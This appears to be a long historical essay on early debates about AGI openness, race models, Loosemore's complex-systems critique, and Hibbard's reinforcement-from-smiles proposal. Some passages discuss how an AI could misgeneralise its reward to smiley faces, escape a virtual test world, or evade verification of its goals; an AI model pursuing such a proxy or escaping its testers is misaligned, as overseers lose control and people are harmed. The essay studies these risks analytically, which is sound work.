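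He rejected the comparison with nuclear secrets, which humanity has arguably benefited from keeping. A small elite that controls nuclear weapons has reason not to use them, since using them destroys wealth and the elite's legitimacy, whereas one that controls a superhuman AI could use it selfishly, lose nothing, and become more powerful.

The main objection to publishing a design is that it also becomes available to malicious and incompetent people. Hibbard answered that benign and competent people should build AI first and use it to stop the others. He expected them to have time, because progress up to the human level would be gradual and years or decades might pass before any explosive growth. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hibbard added that early human-level AI would need computing resources that few institutions have, so governments could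 detect secret projects. He also asked how anyone could know that a "Dr. Good" working in secret really was good.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed about a factual question, the resources a seed AI would need, as well as about politics. If it needed as few as Yudkowsky feared, a small group could run a published design unnoticed, and Hibbard's safeguard would fail. Hibbard had released the visualisation program Vis5D as open source in 1989 and found the community around it generous, but that experience can't settle the question because nobody can do much harm with a program that draws weather data.

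Hibbard's question about Dr. Good is harder to answer for a group that asks the public to trust its secret work, because the group needs some way to show that it deserves that trust. The opening post of *Self-improving AGI* recommended a semi-covert international project, arguing that most people would never consent to self-improving AGI. A commenter replied that anyone who had said this in public would be a liability to any later project, since people would have less reason to believe that the project was really open.

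### A theory of Friendliness kept secret

A solution to the problem of Friendliness that the Singularity Institute kept secret would help only if the institute built the first AGI itself, because any other team would build without it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the institute has a 5% chance of being first, and the theory cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 20% for any builder who uses it. If the institute keeps the theory secret, the overall chance of disaster is 48.5%. If it publishes, and half of the other possible winners use the theory, the chance falls to about 34.3%. Publishing is then the better choice unless it adds more than about 14 percentage points of risk in other ways, such as by helping a careless team finish sooner.

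The case for secrecy is stronger if the institute is likely to win, if other builders would ignore the theory, or if the theory is most of what they need to build an AGI. Yudkowsky's circle had some reason to expect other teams to ignore it, because few AGI designers accepted that Friendliness was a problem. But that is also a reason to publish arguments that might persuade them.

The institute could instead wait until one team was clearly ahead and give it the theory privately. It would have to identify the leader correctly and win its trust early enough for the team to use the theory. Yudkowsky himself believes that a builder can't leave safety for later, which makes the timing difficult. If he is right, a team that receives the theory near the end may have to start again, and a hard takeoff would leave no time for that.

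### Openness in the short run and the long run

Bostrom treated the question more systematically in 2017. He used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely on algorithms and scientific ideas, and he considered other kinds of openness separately.

He thought that almost any increase in openness was desirable in the short run, because letting more people use an existing algorithm costs little and spreads the benefits through the economy. Over a longer period, a rule requiring all developers to be open might reduce investment, because firms would earn less from their discoveries, or it might speed progress by saving them from duplicating one another's work. He was unsure which effect would be larger. A single developer who chose to be more open would probably speed progress somewhat, especially in theoretical work.

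The long-run effects of openness depend on two problems. The control problem is how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get whoever holds such an AI to use it for the common good. Openness might make AI arrive sooner, leaving less time to solve both. Bostrom suspected that openness would speed up safety research less than other AI research, because safety researchers already publish most of their work. But he didn't expect openness to change the arrival date by much, and he gave this effect little weight.

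He was more concerned that openness would bring competitors closer together. If everybody has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Suppose the leading team needs six months to install and test its controls after the AI is otherwise complete. It can take that time if it has a two-year lead, but if several teams are only weeks behind, pausing lets the least careful of them take the lead. A close race also makes it harder to choose a safe AI that runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. But openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, and it lets outsiders help with safety.

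His verdicts differed according to what a developer discloses.

| Subject of openness | Bostrom's verdict | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, dangerous close to the arrival of advanced AI | Rivals draw level, so the leader can't afford to pause |
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, provided that little else leaks out with them | Outsiders can use and improve them |
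| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may become tighter |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally good | Rivals who trust one another have less reason to cut corners |

Bostrom's verdict on safety methods is the closest to a rule that the institute could have followed, but its condition raises the problem of overlap again, because his two verdicts conflict when a safety result is also a capability result.

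Timing also matters. If advanced AI is far off, anything a developer publishes today will probably have reached everyone by the final stage, so publishing it does little to make the race closer. A project could therefore publish openly at first and stop later, but if it is free to stop, its early openness no longer assures outsiders of a share in the benefits. On Yudkowsky's 1999 timetable for a seed AI, almost any important result would have come near the end, whereas a researcher who expected AGI in the middle of the century could have published the same result with much less worry.

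Bostrom called his conclusions tentative, and they depend on whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a stronger reason to want AI quickly, since almost 1% of them die each year. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations will care more about avoiding a permanent catastrophe and will accept delay.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study the effect of close competition. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and each can gain speed by neglecting safety.

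| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with risk-taking |
| s | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level, under three states of knowledge.

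If no team knows any capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. It also raises the chance that it wins and causes a disaster by ε/n. Teams therefore choose s = µ/(en), where the gain equals the added risk, or complete safety if µ/(en) exceeds 1.

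If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams are more careful than weaker ones. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

If every team has full information, the leader only has to deter the team in second place. When the leader's safety level is s and its advantage in capability is Δ, the second team can overtake only by accepting a safety level of about s − Δ, which is then also its chance of a successful AI. If it holds back, it gets (1 − e)s from the leader's success, where e is the level of enmity between teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level at which the leader can stay ahead. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so it accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

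Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. The formulas produce the following figures for three cases.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger, though not in every case. In their model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives. When teams already know their own capabilities, also knowing their rivals' is more dangerous if enmity is high, but can be safer if enmity is low and capability matters little. The risk also depends on the number of teams. With e = 1 and µ = 2, it is 60% for five teams that know nothing and 42% for two teams that know everything.

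In this model, information means knowledge of who is ahead, not of how to build an AI. A failure claim can supply it. If a critic shows convincingly that Novamente will stall, rival teams learn that they have one fewer competitor and can take more care. Publishing a design raises the capability of everyone who reads it, an effect the model leaves out. That could shrink the leader's advantage or bring in new teams, and judging by the formulas, both are usually dangerous.

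The model also assumes that every team understands the risk it is taking, which was the point in dispute on the mailing lists. A designer who thinks disaster is impossible sees no reason to take precautions, however far ahead he is. An argument that changes his mind may reduce the danger more than his knowledge of the competition increases it, but the model omits this effect.

### What later models changed

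In the original model, the highest score always wins, as if research involved no luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption with a parameter m, called decisiveness. When m is zero, the outcome is a coin toss. As m grows, a small lead becomes more likely to win. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives about 95%.

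For the values they plotted, m = 6 is also roughly the point above which public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge, as Armstrong and colleagues found for high enmity. Below it, public knowledge is safer. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. The second effect is larger only when a small advantage is nearly sure to decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which research will succeed. AGI in 2005 fits that description, so the model gives little support for hiding how far each project had got.

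The researchers illustrated the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows how the mechanism could work, but it doesn't test the model because the researchers chose it to fit.

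Experiments can test whether people behave as such models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants who repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves raised a player's risk of a setback if they won. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe moves. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when behind. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the risk fell only on the player rather than on everyone. If the patterns hold up, openness about precautions could make rivals more or less cautious, depending on how careful it shows a developer to be.

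Other recent models allow rivals to make agreements, which the 2013 model didn't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can agree to slow down, but each sees the other's progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build by cheating before its rival responds, so secrecy makes the agreement harder to keep. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. Sharing technical work can therefore slow a race under the right conditions.

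### Five groups with the same result

All these models concern rivals who want to win, but groups that want only the common good can also publish too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered several groups, any one of which can take an action that affects everyone. Each group estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

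Suppose five groups independently reach the same dangerous result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. Each group has a 90% chance of keeping quiet. The chance that all five do so is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 41%. In general, with N groups and an error rate of p, it is

chance of release = 1 − (1 − p)^N

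Too much secrecy is a much smaller risk. If the result were safe and each group had a 10% chance of wrongly withholding it, all five would withhold it only once in 100,000 cases.

The calculation assumes that the groups' errors are independent. If all five had read the same papers and made the same mistakes, the chance of release would be only 10%. The researchers on SL4 read one another constantly, so their errors were probably correlated, and the true figure for such a community would lie between 10% and the calculated figure. The model also assumes that one publication is as bad as five, which is reasonable for an idea that anyone can copy.

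Bostrom and colleagues proposed that groups in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could pool their reasoning, although discussing a dangerous result may itself spread it. They could also vote. If publication needed a majority of the five, the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 41% to just under 1%. Groups that can't communicate could each imagine how such a vote would go, or demand stronger evidence before publishing. Biologists actually coordinated in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar could agree on guidelines.

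A single group can achieve much less. If one of the five resolves never to publish, the chance of release drops only from 41% to 34%, because the other four may still publish. Its secrecy matters more if nobody else has the result, or if a delay would give people time to prepare. A group often can't tell which situation it is in. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell no one. He assumed, correctly, that others could discover the same thing.

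Bostrom and his co-authors raised a historical objection to their own argument. Many advances came from people who defied their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to others with access to them. They replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it did some good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a later forum post, observes that people tend to cite the argument when they want to stop others from acting. The same caution applies to a vote on publishing a failure claim if the voters are the designers whose work it would discredit, because they have their own reasons to call it dangerous.

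## Richard Loosemore's critique on the SL4 list, 2005 to 2006

In September 2005, Richard Loosemore refused to discuss alternatives to the Singularity Institute's approach to AGI until people on SL4 had understood his objection to the whole approach. His reason for keeping technical ideas private was different from the fear of helping someone build a dangerous machine.

Loosemore (2005) had been more forthcoming in the summer. On 17 August, *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* outlined how he thought a seed AI would have to work. It would have an intelligence and, underneath it, a motivational system that determined what the intelligence felt compelled to do. The default motive would be curiosity, since without it the AI "just lies in the crib and dribbles".

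By early September Loosemore had also sent the list a post called "Retrenchment", because he thought people there were dismissing complex systems research without understanding it. In the argument that followed, he and Yudkowsky sorted researchers into lettered communities and told each other what to study. Yudkowsky asked for one example of chaos theory helping to predict a specific outcome better than chance, and promised to put the subject at the top of his reading list if the case was good enough. On 7 September Loosemore answered that chaos theory was a different subject from complex systems and had no relevance to AI, and set out his argument from the beginning.

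### Local rules and global behaviour

Loosemore was concerned with systems of many fairly simple parts that compute, exchange messages and adapt. Most such systems behave chaotically, and some freeze soon after they start. A few settle into orderly large-scale patterns that nobody seems able to derive mathematically from the rules the parts follow. He called these complex systems and said similar patterns turn up in systems with very different rules.

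His example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970. It takes place on a grid of cells, each either live or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce gliders, small patterns that move diagonally across the grid, and glider guns, which emit gliders endlessly. Loosemore thought that no set of equations would ever derive a description of all the regular forms from the rules.

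Conway's own experience supports Loosemore. Although Conway wrote the rules of the Game of Life, he wrongly guessed that no pattern could grow forever. He offered a $50 prize to anyone who could settle the question, and a team at MIT won it by finding the first glider gun.

Loosemore thought AGI designers were making a similar guess. They wanted a system that reasoned well as a whole, so they gave its parts rules that looked like good reasoning, such as updating probabilities by Bayes' rule. But a complete AGI also needs machinery for learning new concepts and connecting them to the world, and he expected this machinery to make the system complex. He compared the designers to someone tiling a gently curved surface with flat tiles. The first few tiles fit because the surface looks flat close up, but they stop fitting as the pattern spreads.

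He gave no example of Bayesian parts combining badly, but belief propagation is a good one. In this method, each node in a network of variables uses the rules of probability to compute messages for its neighbours. If the network has no loops, every node ends up with the correct probability. In a network with loops, evidence can return to the node that sent it and be counted twice, so the messages may never settle, or may settle on wrong answers. Engineers still use it very successfully on networks full of loops to decode noisy signals, but they have to analyse or run the whole network to find out how well it works.

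This supports a moderate version of the critique, that Bayesian parts don't guarantee a Bayesian whole. Loosemore's prediction that a Bayesian AGI would seize up needed the stronger claim that they rarely produce one, which this doesn't show. For that claim, he relied on a trend among the adaptive systems that complexity researchers had studied. His most detailed example was Life, whose cells follow fixed rules and never learn. He also gave no way to tell whether a proposed AGI would be complex without building it. When he reposted the argument in 2006, he added that he wasn't saying a Bayesian AGI must be complex, only that there were overwhelming indications it would be.

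### Epicycles and ellipses

When Yudkowsky challenged Loosemore to name three subtleties of intelligence that Bayesian theory could not describe, he meant a strong version of the theory, known as AIXI. It combines Bayesian decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's method for assigning starting probabilities. Solomonoff's method covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. Running AIXI would take infinite computing power.

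Loosemore thought this made the challenge empty. Ptolemaic astronomers could always have met a similar one by adding epicycles (circles whose centres move around other circles), regardless of what actually moved the planets.

Yudkowsky replied that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler, not because they are easier to compute. He imagined that planets moved in ellipses but that ellipses took too much computation. Astronomers would have to approximate them with epicycles, and would choose better epicycles if they knew about the ellipses. In the same way, he thought, designers who must approximate Bayesian reasoning to save computation should know what they are approximating.

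On 8 September Loosemore answered with a passage from an astronomy textbook. Copernicus had kept circular motion, so he still needed epicycles and ended up with at least as many circles as the older models. No observation favoured his model over Ptolemy's, so he could appeal only to simplicity and elegance. Loosemore said he was doing something similar. He argued that complexity researchers had never seen an adaptive system with the same character as its parts, so a Bayesian AGI made of Bayesian parts would be a freak. By Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, he concluded that people shouldn't expect to build one.

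Loosemore and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different claims. Loosemore accused the Bayesians of mistaking a description of intelligence for its mechanism. Yudkowsky had already told him that Bayesian theory measured the power of an intelligence, much as engineers measure lift, and that knowing how to measure lift isn't the same as knowing how to build an aeroplane. His own theory of the mechanism was much more elaborate than Bayes' rule. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described a system of specialised, interdependent processes on five levels, from code up to deliberation.

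Yudkowsky also asked Loosemore for an equation from complexity theory that made predictions about cognitive systems. Loosemore was entitled to refuse, because a warning about the limits of prediction can be correct without making new predictions. But without such an equation, Yudkowsky had little reason to spend his limited study time on complexity theory. He said he was open to discovering that he had been foolish to work without it.

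### Wilson on predictability

Loosemore's charge fitted Michael Wilson better, because Wilson did want Bayesian parts. On 20 September Wilson clarified his position in twelve numbered points. He thought any AGI whose Friendliness could survive strong verification would have to be "Bayesian from the ground up". He wanted to keep its goals within certain bounds, and was happy for any amount of complexity to occur inside them. He wasn't trying to predict everything it would do, which he agreed was impossible.

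Loosemore argued that if working AGIs are complex, nobody can guarantee their Friendliness. This argument has a gap, because a system can be unpredictable in most respects and still obey a strict limit. In Conway's Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its immediate neighbours, so one can prove that no pattern spreads faster than one cell per step, however complicated it becomes.

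No method can tell for every starting pattern in Life whether it will eventually die out, because people have built working computers out of Life's patterns, and so Turing's result about whether programs stop applies to it. A guarantee of Friendliness is possible if keeping an AI's goals within bounds is like Life's speed limit, but may be impossible if it is like predicting whether a pattern dies out. Nobody on SL4 had shown which comparison was right.

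Wilson thought a guarantee was probably possible for an AGI with unlimited computing power. The critical question was whether a practical design could satisfy the same theory, and he knew of nobody else working on it. At first, the theory's constraints seemed to him to rule out any practical design, because they excluded nearly all the powerful techniques he knew, such as genetic algorithms and neural networks that change their own connections. He now believed he had found replacements, but offered this only as a personal opinion. If a guarantee proved impossible, he would accept going ahead with the best methods available, perhaps after finding ways to increase human intelligence.

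Wilson's method was to restrict how the components of an AGI could interact. If each component was rational and a rational framework joined them, he wrote, the whole would be rational too. Loosemore rejected this step from parts to whole, and Wilson said he had no space to explain fully what he meant by "rational". The definition matters because every node in belief propagation follows the rules of probability, but whether the whole does depends on the network. Wilson's framework would have to exclude arrangements that make the whole irrational, without making the system too slow or too weak to be intelligent.

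### What Loosemore asked for and what he gave

In his message of 8 September, Loosemore wrote that other approaches would lead to AGI but that he refused "to be drawn into that discussion" until people understood his argument. In the same message, he had an imaginary complexity theorist demand a working system from the Bayesians.

This was partly fair, because the Bayesians claimed their approach would work, and his objection to it didn't depend on having a design of his own. He also had a practical reason to wait. If he had described an alternative, people on the list could have spent the autumn criticising it and ignored the objection.

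But Loosemore also told the Bayesians not to send any more proofs, demonstrations or arguments that their core ideas were free of complexity, because the problem would arise in the rest of the system. They could then reply only with a complete design or a working AGI, which people who feared a hard takeoff had most reason to withhold. A small program that learned its own concepts in a simulated world would have tested, at much less risk, whether Bayesian parts keep working together as they learn.

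His condition for ending his silence was also unfair, because he alone decided whether readers had understood him. He could mistake someone who understood the argument and disagreed for someone who had missed the point. He also said he would ignore any further posts at that level.

The comparison with Copernicus doesn't help Loosemore, because Copernicus published his system. Astronomers could count its circles and see that it was no simpler than Ptolemy's. Loosemore didn't need to offer a design to apply Occam's razor to the idea of a Bayesian AGI, but without one, nobody could apply it to the approaches he believed in.

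### "Loosemore's Proposal"

The refusal lasted less than seven weeks. By 24 October Loosemore had made a proposal, and Wilson answered him twice that day in the thread "Loosemore's Proposal". Neither message quotes anyone asking for a proposal. The passages Wilson quotes respond to arguments about formal proof and the difficulty of building a human-like AGI, so Loosemore may have volunteered the proposal.

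Loosemore proposed a way to search for an architecture instead of describing one. As Wilson quoted him, he wanted a development environment in which researchers could quickly build large numbers of systems and study the effects of changing the rules the parts followed. They would give the systems the same data and compare their internal behaviour. Designers of logic-based AI could use the environment too, though Loosemore expected it to embarrass them into showing how their mechanisms worked with real senses and motors. The proposal follows from his critique, because if nobody can deduce how the parts will behave together, researchers have to try many combinations.

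For safety, he returned to the motivational system he had outlined in August, which would be separate from the goals the AI was pursuing at any moment. Researchers would test different motivational systems in small AIs interacting in simple virtual worlds. They would watch how stable the AIs were, how well they cooperated and how they responded to threats, and might even follow their "thoughts" for early signs of breakdown.

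Wilson thought the approach was neither new nor safe. He wrote that researchers had been experimenting with mixtures of simple interacting mechanisms for at least two decades, and that only a small group still held the views Loosemore attacked. Loosemore asked for one case in which someone had systematically varied the parts of complete AGIs in search of stability. No complete AGI existed, but Wilson offered Eurisko, a self-modifying program for which Douglas Lenat had tried hundreds of handwritten rules of thumb.

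Wilson's objection to the pace of the search was stronger. Loosemore hoped to test 100 designs a week. Wilson replied that people can't invent designs that quickly unless the designs are very simple or very similar. Even if researchers only had to choose among ready-made options, 20 independent yes-or-no choices would give 1,048,576 possible designs, and testing them all at 100 a week would take about 200 years. Researchers could save time by learning from each batch which changes help, but that works best when a small change in the parts makes a small change in the whole, and Loosemore's own argument gives reason to doubt that it will.

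Wilson said the motivational experiments weren't unreasonable in themselves and resembled some that Goertzel favoured, but he called them "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic". He thought that designing a Friendly motivational system by trial and error would probably get everyone killed. That depends on how capable the AIs are, since one too weak to improve itself or escape its virtual world can fail many times without harming anyone. Wilson also doubted that the results would generalise. This objection is harder to answer, because a motivational system that is stable in a weak AI may not be stable in a strong one.

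The thread also showed how little the institute's side had disclosed of its own approach. When Loosemore attacked logic-based AI, Wilson replied that Loosemore was not describing Wilson's approach. That may have been true, but Wilson hadn't published his approach, so Loosemore had no accurate description to work from. Wilson agreed that AI needed a research methodology but didn't explain the one he had in mind. He pointed to Yudkowsky's 2002 paper for a way to connect an AI's internal symbols to things in the world, but admitted that it offered an abstract solution "without much constructive detail".

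Loosemore called the institute's work on Friendliness armchair speculation. Wilson said he wasn't developing a theory of Friendliness himself, but that such theories take years of work on simpler precursors. He compared this work to theoretical physics, but the comparison is a poor defence of unpublished work, because physicists publish their precursors and other physicists find the mistakes. Wilson said his own design was unfinished and that he lacked the resources to work faster. He didn't claim in these messages that it was too dangerous to publish, so neither man was withholding his ideas as an information hazard.

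### The 2006 repost and Loosemore's later work

The argument resumed in 2006 over a question in psychology. Yudkowsky had posted part of a book chapter about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

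Loosemore (2006) took up the example on 3 May in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*. He thought that people reading the two options together would naturally take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, in which case they had made no mistake. He connected this with AGI, arguing that researchers who saw human thought as bad probability calculation might overlook mechanisms more powerful than calculating probabilities. The ambiguity he described can explain only part of the result. Tversky and Kahneman had already tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and more than half of the people they asked still made the error.

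By August the dispute had turned to Loosemore's competence. He had cited his discussions with several psychologists of reasoning. On 25 August Yudkowsky wrote that he had looked up two of them and found no papers by them on heuristics and biases, and that Loosemore didn't know the field existed. The next evening Loosemore reposted his collected writings in a series of messages. The second contained the complex-systems critique, and the ninth gave his side of the Linda dispute. The timing suggests that he wanted readers to judge him by his arguments. Although he had posted a proposal ten months earlier, he repeated, unchanged, his refusal to discuss other approaches.

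Within days Yudkowsky banned Loosemore from SL4. Loosemore later said the ban came after he had offered to let an outside expert settle the dispute. An expert could have helped with the psychology, which had a large experimental literature, but the complex-systems argument would have been harder to judge because there was no accepted theory of intelligence.

Loosemore continued the argument on the AGI list, where he presented it as a question of risk. He said intelligence might depend on a small amount of complexity that looks like noise, and a designer who left it out to make the system cleaner might never find a way to put it back. He concluded that the safest course was to copy the human mind as closely as possible. This was a more definite recommendation than he had given on SL4 in September 2005, but it was still not a design.

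Loosemore also wrote a book chapter about the Singularity with Goertzel, and then turned to the dangers of AGI. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* argued that the popular scenarios in which an AI programmed to be friendly does something terrible are logically incoherent. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay version of the argument, suggested that such an AI would detect the incoherence in its design and modify itself to become more stable and probably safer. He preferred systems in which many weak constraints together define a concept such as friendliness, so that no single badly written rule decides what the AI does.

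These later claims are hard to reconcile with his critique. In 2005 he had said that designers couldn't be sure what an AGI would do as a whole until they had built it, but now he was predicting that a class of AGIs nobody had built would notice and correct their own faults. An AI might also understand that its designers had meant something else, and have no motive to do what they meant.

### How the critique looks now

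Large neural networks have since borne out part of Loosemore's argument. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, and training adjusts billions of connections until the network predicts the next word in a text well. Nobody deduced from those rules that the networks could write software or prove theorems, and developers found out only by building and testing them. The networks also learn their own concepts instead of receiving them from programmers, and Loosemore had said that learning and grounding were always the hardest part.

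Their success doesn't refute Wilson, who had accepted that people might build an AI through emergence but thought that doing so would be dangerous. It also doesn't show that a thoroughly Bayesian AGI would seize up, because nobody has built one.

The training method also supports Yudkowsky's distinction between measuring intelligence and building it. Developers score each prediction by the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next:

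loss = −log₂(probability given to the correct word)

A network that gave the word a probability of 1/2 loses one bit, and one that gave it 1/8 loses three. Probability theory supplies the measure of success, but the programmers don't have to write Bayesian rules into the network.

Researchers have found that this loss falls smoothly as they add data, computing power and connections, so they can estimate how well a large network will predict text by training smaller ones. This is a global regularity of the kind Loosemore described, since they found it by experiment rather than deriving it from the rules for each neuron. But it also lets builders know something important about a large system before they build it. They have had more difficulty predicting which abilities it will have.

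Complexity theory contributed little to this progress. Wilson had complained that the field produced a lot of hype and few useful predictions, and said that real examples would easily change his mind. Loosemore's warning was about what designers couldn't deduce, and it didn't help them choose between architectures. Developers did experiment widely, as he had urged, but they gained more from making a few kinds of network much larger than from comparing hundreds of different designs.

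Developers still can't prove that a large neural network will keep to the goals they intended. They depend on tests and monitoring, the sort of "other indications" of Friendliness that Loosemore thought might be available. The lack of a proof fits his argument and Wilson's equally well, since Wilson thought many neural networks were difficult or impossible to use in a system that needed strong verification.

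Some developers want to recover the kind of control that Wilson had in mind. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and a Humanist Future of AI*, by the AI company Conjecture, describes current methods as informal and "full of slop", and calls for engineers to develop, test and maintain AIs as they do other software. Conjecture also accepts that neural networks arose because traditional software methods couldn't solve the problems people wanted solved. Loosemore was right to doubt that designers could write down the mechanisms of intelligence in advance, but he did not show that engineers could never learn to control the systems they found by experiment.

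## Disputes with researchers who had published designs

Unlike Loosemore, who had no design for his opponents to inspect, Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard had published their proposals. Their main critic, Yudkowsky, had disowned his own early designs and kept most of his newer theory private.

### Four objections to Novamente

In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Goertzel (2004) described how people reacted to drafts of the Novamente book. He was interested only in complaints from readers who thought some AGI design could work, and he listed four of them.

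| Objection | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| The design has too many parts to coordinate | He would have liked a simpler one, but the simpler designs he found looked unworkable, and the brain is complicated too |
| Its two learning methods aren't powerful enough | A combination of them would probably be enough |
| The programmers build in too much, and the system should organise itself | Pure self-organisation would take too much time, processing power and memory |
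| Logic should emerge from simpler processes | Novamente's logic also worked below the level of symbols, and the brain has built-in learning rules as well |

The complaint about learning methods concerned the Bayesian Optimization Algorithm (BOA) and probabilistic term logic (PTL). BOA tests a batch of candidate solutions, builds a probability model of what the best ones have in common, and uses the model to generate the next batch. PTL draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain premises. Goertzel thought the design needed BOA to learn programs of 500 to 1,000 elements, and he hoped closer integration with PTL would make this possible. If each element could take only two values, there would be 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, programs of 500 elements. BOA could find a good one only by quickly discovering which elements belong together.

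Readers who wanted a better algorithm than BOA most often supposed that a detailed understanding of the brain would reveal one. Goertzel called this a "mystery algorithm" because none of them named it, but they could doubt that BOA would work on programs of 500 elements without naming an alternative. Measurements of how BOA slowed down as programs grew from 10 elements to 50 or 100 would have been better evidence than a rival algorithm, and Goertzel was in the best position to provide them.

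The readers' doubts look reasonable in hindsight. In December 2005 Goertzel estimated that a small, dedicated team with a good design such as Novamente could build an AGI in three to eight years, and nobody did. Later general-purpose systems depended on training very large neural networks with a basic method known since the 1980s. Novamente didn't properly test the objections, however, because it never had the full-time team Goertzel wanted. When he posted his summary, his colleagues were trying to raise $80,000 for the next stage, an agent that would talk and act in a simulated world.

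Yudkowsky's main worry was safety, which none of the four objections addressed. A week later, in *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2004) told Corwin that building a Friendly AI meant using only algorithms whose success he could explain. The algorithms had to fit into one complete theory, and he would avoid self-modification that was only probably correct. A method like BOA, which generates programs by sampling, would have difficulty meeting that standard however well it performed.

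### Hibbard and the smiley faces

Hibbard's proposal, published in a journal in 2001, was much shorter than Goertzel's. He wanted to give intelligent machines emotions instead of laws. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, as the source of their basic values. The intelligent machines would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they weren't, and would learn to predict what would make people happy.

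In a 2006 draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was helping to edit, Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of failure. He compared it with a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, but it illustrates a real fault. The proposed smiley-face AI would make the same kind of mistake.

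Hibbard replied that specific examples, which he thought failed for trivial reasons, did not demonstrate a general problem. He asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence or at friendliness. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, answered that he was discussing friendliness and that the problem was general. He argued that any AI can tell a smiley face from a human smile, since the two images differ, but the difficulty is getting it to put them in different categories.

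He gave an example in which designers label 3 human smiles as good and 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars as bad. The AI later meets 18 new objects, including 2 human smiles and 3 smiley faces. The rules "human smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all 15 labelled examples but give different results for the smiley faces. If the designers assume nothing else, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort the new objects, all consistent with the labels. The AI must therefore start with some preference between rules, and extra computing power doesn't guarantee that its preference will match the designers'.

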